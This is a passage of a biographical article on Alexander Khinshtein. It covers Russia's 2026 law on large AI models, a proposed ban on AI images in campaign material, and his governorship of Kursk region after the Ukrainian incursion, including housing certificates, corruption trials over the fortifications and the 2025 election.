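Kalinina reports in *Комитет Думы одобрил запрет на ИИ-образы людей в предвыборной агитации* that the Duma's committee on legislation backed a ban on AI images of people in campaign material, with an exception for candidates. The committee's backing alone did not make the ban law. The exception would be fairly harmless if it only let candidates use AI images of themselves, but if it also let campaigns use AI images of their opponents, it would permit the fakes that voters most need protection from.

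On 19 September 2026, during voting, Ella Pamfilova, head of the Central Election Commission, said the danger of election deepfakes was very high (RT's *Памфилова заявила об опасности производства дипфейков с помощью ИИ на выборах* (2026)). Such a ban would set one of the "defined boundaries" Khinshtein had called for, but only for campaigns.

### The general law of 2026

The draft that deputies discussed in April 2025 was the strictest version of a general AI law. It would have banned AI systems with an "unacceptable level of risk" and made developers liable for harm their neural networks caused, www1.ru reports. On 18 March 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development published its own draft. According to Paschenko, it was the first AI bill that a federal ministry or agency had officially published. He objected that it left the important questions, including how to assess risk and what safety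 requirements to impose, to later government rules.

The government submitted a bill to the Duma on 25 June. Deputies passed it at first reading on 7 July and at second and third readings the next day. The Federation Council approved it on 17 July and Putin signed it on 26 July, according to Kuznetsov's (2026) *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России*.

The law applies to "large foundation models", defined as general-purpose programs with at least a billion parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns. *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026), by the legal news agency RAPSI, explains the law's two main categories. A Russian company must develop a "sovereign" model at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process. A "national" model also needs a Russian developer but may include foreign components under an open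 licence. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a check that they comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". In return, their developers get state support, including access to government data for training.

Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on the two categories, labelling and intellectual property follow on 1 March 2027.

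Russia has the separate AI law that Khinshtein wanted, but it is less general than he suggested. A small program that scores loan applications would fall outside the definition, however much it affects people's lives. Volodin called the law a framework, left the government to write the detailed rules, and said the Duma must return to its main provisions before the end of the year (the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026)).

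The law goes only a little way beyond voluntary commitments. According to RAPSI's detailed account, sites and programs with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia must give people the means to label AI material, but each user decides whether to do so, and the law creates no new offences or penalties. That account doesn't support the description of "strict rules" on the use and labelling of AI content that Stoforandova (2026) gives in *Путин утвердил базовый закон о развитии искусственного интеллекта в России*, a shorter report for Channel Five. The internet laws of 2020 and 2021 also used the figure of 500,000. To that extent legislators did treat AI like the internet, but without the fines that made the earlier laws effective.

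The law comes closer to what he wanted on technical progress. The government dropped restrictions on cross-border AI after companies warned that these could lead to a complete ban on foreign neural networks, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports. Developers may also train models on copyrighted works that are publicly available and have no technical barrier against analysis. But the government can now decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed. Systems that already use large models are exempt from this until September 2032, provided they process and store their data in Russia. Whether the power helps or hinders progress will depend on how good the Russian models are, because a hospital that had to give up a better foreign model would benefit little from technological independence.

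The law falls furthest short of Khinshtein's remarks on human control. According to mskagency.ru's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ*, its definition of a large foundation model mentions goals "set by a human", but this describes the model and doesn't oblige anyone to supervise it. The law also defines AI as technology that can improve its own functions and find solutions without a preset algorithm, which is close to the unsupervised evolution that worried Khinshtein. The compulsory check on values gives the state some control over models, but not the kind he described, because a model could pass the check and still act in ways its operators neither expected nor wanted.

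None of this shows that Khinshtein influenced the law. The government wrote it, Grigorenko oversaw the work, and the Duma passed it 19 months after Khinshtein had left. Where the law matches his aims, the most likely reason is that many Russian officials shared them.

It is unclear whether he has spoken about AI as governor. Governors have no vote on federal laws, and the reports on this law quote Volodin and Grigorenko. Putin created a presidential commission on AI in February 2026, and Paschenko writes that governors or their administrations were to set up similar bodies in the regions. Merkel (2026), in *Поймали в нейросети*, reports that the number of deepfakes in Russia grew tenfold in two and a half years, with about 900 identified by September 2026, and that recent prominent cases involved heads of regions, including a fake video of the governor of Kuzbass.

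## Governing Kursk region since December 2024

Ukrainian forces had been in Kursk region for four months when Khinshtein became its acting governor. They crossed the border on 6 August 2024 and occupied several districts, and by November Russia had retaken only about half of the lost territory. According to IStories, 150,000 people fled, in a region of just over a million, and local officials counted about 100 people killed and more than 350 injured by shelling.

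### How Smirnov lost the post

The governor at the time, Alexey Smirnov, had no authority over the army or the border guards, but he was responsible for evacuation and relief, and both went badly. Novaya Gazeta Europe describes evacuations that officials promised and then postponed or abandoned. Some residents left without their documents, and others were trapped in occupied villages.

According to Meduza, most of the displaced expected to return home within weeks. The Kremlin knew early on that retaking the territory would take months, but regional and local officials didn't tell people this. State aid was dwindling in the meantime.

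In November 2024, displaced people from the Sudzha and Glushkovo districts held unauthorised rallies in central Kursk. A village council in Korenevo district published 24 video appeals to Putin about delays in compensation and housing. Moscow sent Deputy Prime Minister Marat Khusnullin. The authorities then called residents to a meeting with Smirnov, where they announced the dismissal of the head of Sudzha district and promised to remove another official. Meduza reported in December that many of the officials Smirnov had promised to dismiss were still in office.

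Putin's decree stated that Smirnov had resigned of his own accord. Roman Starovoyt, who had governed the region until May 2024 and was by then transport minister, attributed the departure to Smirnov's difficulties in communicating with the public. Alexey Gilev, a political analyst in St Petersburg, told Novaya Gazeta Europe that Smirnov's handling of the Sudzha protest was the main reason he lost the trust of the federal authorities. But Gilev didn't consider Smirnov's record unusually bad for a governor in an emergency, and thought he lost his post partly because he had no patrons in Moscow.

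Blaming "communication" suited the Kremlin because it left out both the failure to stop the incursion and the shortage of aid. It also favoured a successor who could communicate better.

### Why Putin chose Khinshtein

Putin publicly explained the appointment on 5 December, saying the region needed "crisis management". He told Khinshtein to draw on his contacts in government and his past work "in security structures", which included Rosgvardiya. He also asked him to restore housing and services, rebuild the economy and, above all, help those most in need.

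Khinshtein had no earlier connection with Kursk. In a June 2026 interview quoted by the state news site Vesti, he recalled telling Putin that he feared he might not cope. By his account, which flatters both men, Putin replied that he would cope and promised to help.

Meduza and IStories reported unofficial explanations for the appointment from unnamed sources. Meduza's sources close to the Kremlin said that Viktor Zolotov, the head of Rosgvardiya, had lobbied for Khinshtein, who still advised him informally on publicity. One said that Khinshtein had wanted a more appealing region, but that refusing Kursk would have meant no further offers. Meduza's sources also described the appointment as "half-reward, half-trial", which could lead to promotion or a return to the Duma. A Kremlin insider told IStories that the message to Khinshtein was that if he couldn't handle the region, "we'll bury you".

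Zolotov's lobbying is plausible because Putin stressed Khinshtein's security background and Rosgvardiya was expected to police the region after Ukrainian troops left. The threat is harder to assess. It may have been a real warning or an insider's colourful summary of what happens to governors who fail.

### Telegram, meetings and rebukes

Khinshtein set out to fill what one local politician called the "information vacuum" under Smirnov. At 4.30 a.m. on 9 December he wrote on Telegram that he was spending the night in his office. He made officials open social media accounts and broadcast cabinet meetings on his page on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. IStories counted nearly 1,500 posts on his channel from late winter to early September 2025. It gives the average as two or three a day, but its total works out at about seven, so one of the figures must be wrong. The same politician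 complained that residents were now "drowning" in information.

When residents protested again in January 2025, Khinshtein went out to meet them. He said he didn't trust all the officials working there and had already sent material on some of them to law enforcement. He had used similar complaints against officials in Samara, but the Kursk officials worked for him. Later that month he spent five hours with displaced residents. Videos of such meetings show him telling a man whose house was partly destroyed that 65,000 roubles was not "pennies", and suggesting that someone who asked when the war would end should join the army.

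This was more contact than Smirnov had offered, but Khinshtein was evidently less open about figures that might embarrass the state than about his arguments with residents. He interrupted a senior official, Mikhail Gorbunov, who was reporting how many drones had been shot down that week, because he thought the information should stay private. Alexey Karnaushko, the acting minister for regional recovery, left his post after Khinshtein reprimanded him for announcing that the incursion had caused 750 billion roubles of damage.

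According to IStories, the mayor of Kurchatov, Igor Korpunkov, declined 5 million roubles for playgrounds because he thought accepting the money would break the budget code. Khinshtein rebuked him without addressing the legal objection, sarcastically thanking him for the lesson and asking if he still didn't want the money.

Khinshtein had five finance ministers in six months and brought in several people from Samara, including a new head of the regional Rosgvardiya. A Kremlin insider told IStories that he "shuffles people, yells, doesn't let anyone work normally". Unnamed critics may have grudges, especially if he dismissed them, but the turnover at the finance ministry is documented and would have made it hard for anyone to learn the job in a region so dependent on federal money.

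An activist in Kursk gave a more favourable, if grudging, assessment: Moscow sent Khinshtein to distribute limited aid so that there would be no scandals, and he succeeded, since the region had seen no major protests after January. People remained dissatisfied, however, and the absence of protests is weak evidence of contentment because Russia punishes unauthorised rallies.

### Housing certificates

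The largest practical question was where displaced residents would live. Families whose homes the fighting destroyed or damaged beyond repair can receive a housing certificate, a state payment that they can spend only on buying another home. Residents of 152 border settlements can get one without having their house inspected. Elsewhere, a commission must examine the building or officials must have images that prove its destruction.

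These rules caused most of the anger at a meeting between Khinshtein and displaced residents, which the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta described in August 2026. A settlement qualifies for the simpler procedure only if 80 per cent of its houses are destroyed. People from Sukhinovka, seven kilometres from the border, argued that it hardly mattered whether a house was still standing if nobody could reach the village. Khinshtein answered that military footage showed 45 of about 400 homes destroyed, so only those 45 households could receive certificates. When the audience asked why another village, Kozyrevka, was on the list, a local official said that one person had been living there in August 2024.

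The residents had the stronger argument about fairness, because a family that can't reach its house loses the use of it as completely as one whose house is ruined. But their proposal would be expensive. Certificates have so far averaged about 6.3 million roubles, so covering all of Sukhinovka would cost some 2.5 billion instead of less than 300 million. The state would also be paying for houses to which some owners might eventually return.

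Proving that a house is damaged is also difficult. One man said a photograph of the front of his house made it look intact, although three of its walls were gone. Khinshtein replied that experts sometimes find such buildings repairable. The authorities now plan to require pictures from several angles, but close to the front line even soldiers with drones can't always take them.

The number of certificates has grown considerably since 2025, according to figures that mostly come from Khinshtein himself.

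| Date | Certificates issued | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 7,000 | Not given |
| Around September 2025 | About 10,500 | Not given |
| 30 June 2026 | More than 16,000 | Over 101 billion roubles |
| 7 November 2026 | 16,556 | Over 104 billion roubles |

The April figure comes from the radio station Govorit Moskva, the next from IStories and the June one from the state news agency RIA Novosti. The latest comes from Kommersant's *Жителям Курской области выделят 1,5 млрд руб. на жилищные сертификаты* (2026), which also reports that more than 15,500 families had already bought homes.

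Residents had submitted more than 30,000 applications by spring 2025, the last published total that IStories could find. The certificates issued by November 2026 cover at most 55 per cent of that number. The true proportion could be higher if many applicants were ineligible or applied twice, or lower if thousands more have applied since.

Progress has also slowed. The region issued around 5,500 certificates between September 2025 and June 2026, but no more than about 550 in the next four months. In November the federal government provided nearly 1.5 billion roubles for another 204, and the money arrived within a week, according to RIA Novosti's *Курская область получила почти 1,5 миллиарда рублей на жилищные сертификаты* (2026). If even half of the remaining applications are valid, 204 certificates will cover few of them. The simplest explanation for the slowdown is that the clear cases are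 finished and the rest depend on inspections that nobody can safely carry out, though a shortage of money would produce a similar slowdown.

A certificate doesn't guarantee a suitable home. One man who had lost his parents' house wanted another with land, but new houses in Kursk came with tiny plots and banks wouldn't accept older private houses as security for a subsidised mortgage. Khinshtein said he was discussing a change with the finance ministry and the central bank.

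### The fortification cases

Meanwhile, investigators were pursuing the people who had built the region's border defences, including the concrete anti-tank pyramids known as "dragon's teeth". Around the time Khinshtein arrived, they detained Vladimir Lukin, the former head of the regional development corporation. In April 2025 they arrested Smirnov and his former deputy Alexey Dedov over the alleged embezzlement of 1 billion roubles. The next day Khinshtein brought a priest to his office and said a lot of sin had accumulated there.

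The court convicted Smirnov of taking bribes, a different offence from the embezzlement first reported. In April 2026 it sentenced him to 14 years in prison and fined him 400 million roubles. It found that he had received more than 20 million roubles, according to Maria Belova (2026) in Vesti. The Kursk regional court upheld the sentence that summer, removing one aggravating circumstance without shortening the term (Vesti). Dedov received 17 years for bribery and also lost his appeal, Argumenty Nedeli reports. In November 2026 another court raised Lukin's sentence from nine years to 14, according to a local news outlet. The court itself confirmed only a co-defendant's sentence to Kommersant (Vesti).

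No court reached a verdict on the allegations against Starovoyt. IStories, citing Kommersant, writes that detained suspects named him during questioning. Putin dismissed him as transport minister on 7 July 2025, and news of his suicide broke later that day. Khinshtein had often mentioned Starovoyt on his channel but posted nothing about his death.

A source close to the Kremlin told IStories that Khinshtein's appointment had helped shift blame for the Ukrainian breakthrough from the army and border guards to officials who "stole something". The convictions are consistent with this claim, but also with the simpler explanation that the officials took bribes and investigators caught them. Neither explains why the troops behind the fortifications failed to hold the border.

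Vladimir Bazarov's case was more awkward for Khinshtein because he had chosen Bazarov himself. Bazarov had overseen construction as deputy governor of neighbouring Belgorod region. In February 2025 Khinshtein gave him similar work in Kursk and thanked Belgorod's governor for a valuable recruit. By August Bazarov was in detention over fortifications in Belgorod. Investigators alleged that he had taken bribes from contractors and ordered anti-tank dragon's teeth of the wrong size, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Экс-замгубернаторов Белгородской области приговорили к 20 и 19 годам колонии* (2026). They put the damage at 1.723 billion roubles (Vedomosti, *МВД оценило ущерб по делу бывшего замглавы Курской области в 1,7 млрд*, 2026).

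On 29 July 2026 a Moscow court found Bazarov guilty, sentenced him to 19 years, fined him 500 million roubles and banned him from state office for ten years (Vesti). His co-defendant Rustem Zainullin appealed and lost in September (Zheleznov, 2026, *Бывшему вице-губернатору Белгородской области не изменили 20-летний приговор*). The outcome of any appeal by Bazarov is unclear.

The verdict concerns Bazarov's earlier job and does not implicate Khinshtein. A United Russia member told IStories that Khinshtein's ignorance of Bazarov's dealings proved that the security services, not he, controlled the region. His ignorance does not prove this, because investigators have good reason not to warn a suspect's employer. The appointment does suggest that Khinshtein's long acquaintance with law enforcement protected him less from such surprises than Putin's remarks implied.

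### The election of September 2025

Khinshtein won a full term in the election of 12 to 14 September 2025 with 406,346 votes, or 86.92 per cent. The Communist Alexey Bobovnikov came second with 5.09 per cent, and turnout was 54.01 per cent.

All three of his opponents had stood against Smirnov a year earlier and lost heavily. Only registered parties could nominate candidates, who also needed signatures from local councillors and mayors, so a popular critic of the authorities would have struggled to get on the ballot. IStories' sources thought the result was settled in advance and only turnout mattered. Voters who disliked Khinshtein could stay at home or choose someone with no realistic chance, so the result doesn't show how many would have preferred a serious rival.

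Smirnov took 65 per cent of the vote in September 2024 on a turnout of about 61 per cent, so roughly 40 per cent of registered voters backed him. For Khinshtein the figure was 47 per cent. Khinshtein may have been more popular, or the regional administration may have worked harder to bring out his supporters. Smirnov's own victory is the best reason for caution about reading support into such results, since displaced residents were protesting in Kursk two months later and he was out of office within three.

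The campaign also affected how residents saw the governor's work. New plaques in schoolyards credited improvements to Khinshtein's support, and the region began distributing another 1,400 housing certificates on 1 September. People complained online about festivals, a bronze statue of a fairy-tale bun in a children's park, and a planned holiday camp with ski slopes. The comments don't show how widespread the anger was, but it is easy to understand, since 5,618 displaced people were still living in 61 temporary centres that August.

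### Recovery and its limits in 2026

On 30 June 2026 Khinshtein reported to Putin in Moscow. The Kremlin's *Meeting with Kursk Region Governor Alexander Khinshtein* (2026) gives a mostly hopeful account, citing nearly 55 billion roubles of investment, agreements worth another 87 billion from the St Petersburg economic forum, and a harvest of 4.2 million tonnes of grain the previous year. Aid to residents and businesses harmed by the fighting had reached 248 billion roubles through 65 measures.

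These are official figures, and the forum agreements are promises to invest that companies may not keep. The aid total is large, but only a third of the damage estimate from before Karnaushko's departure. The two numbers measure slightly different things, but comparing them gives an idea of how much remains to be done.

By the Kremlin's own account, some economic indicators had fallen, farmers couldn't use some of the most fertile land, and builders couldn't complete the first stage of reconstruction because parts of the border area were unsafe. In the safer places, the first 14 public buildings were nearly ready. Five weeks later, the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote that displaced residents faced a third winter away from home and that Glushkovo district came under attack every day. The governor, his critics and the newspaper largely agree about conditions in the border area. The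 region's economy as a whole may well be recovering even though the border districts are not.

In May Putin replaced the governors of Belgorod and Bryansk, the two neighbouring regions on the Ukrainian border, and rumours spread that Khinshtein would leave for a senior post in Moscow. In July Khinshtein called the rumours a conspiracy theory and said he was staying, Lenta.ru reports. He added that people had predicted his early departure ever since his appointment. On 5 October he returned to the region after rehabilitation following a road accident (RIA Novosti).

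He was still governor on 5 December 2026, two years after his appointment. In a post quoted by RIA Novosti, he recalled sleepless nights when his phone never went quiet. He wrote that not everything was working out, but that his administration was honest and open with people and did not ignore any significant problem. He hoped to write a book, possibly several, about the experience one day.
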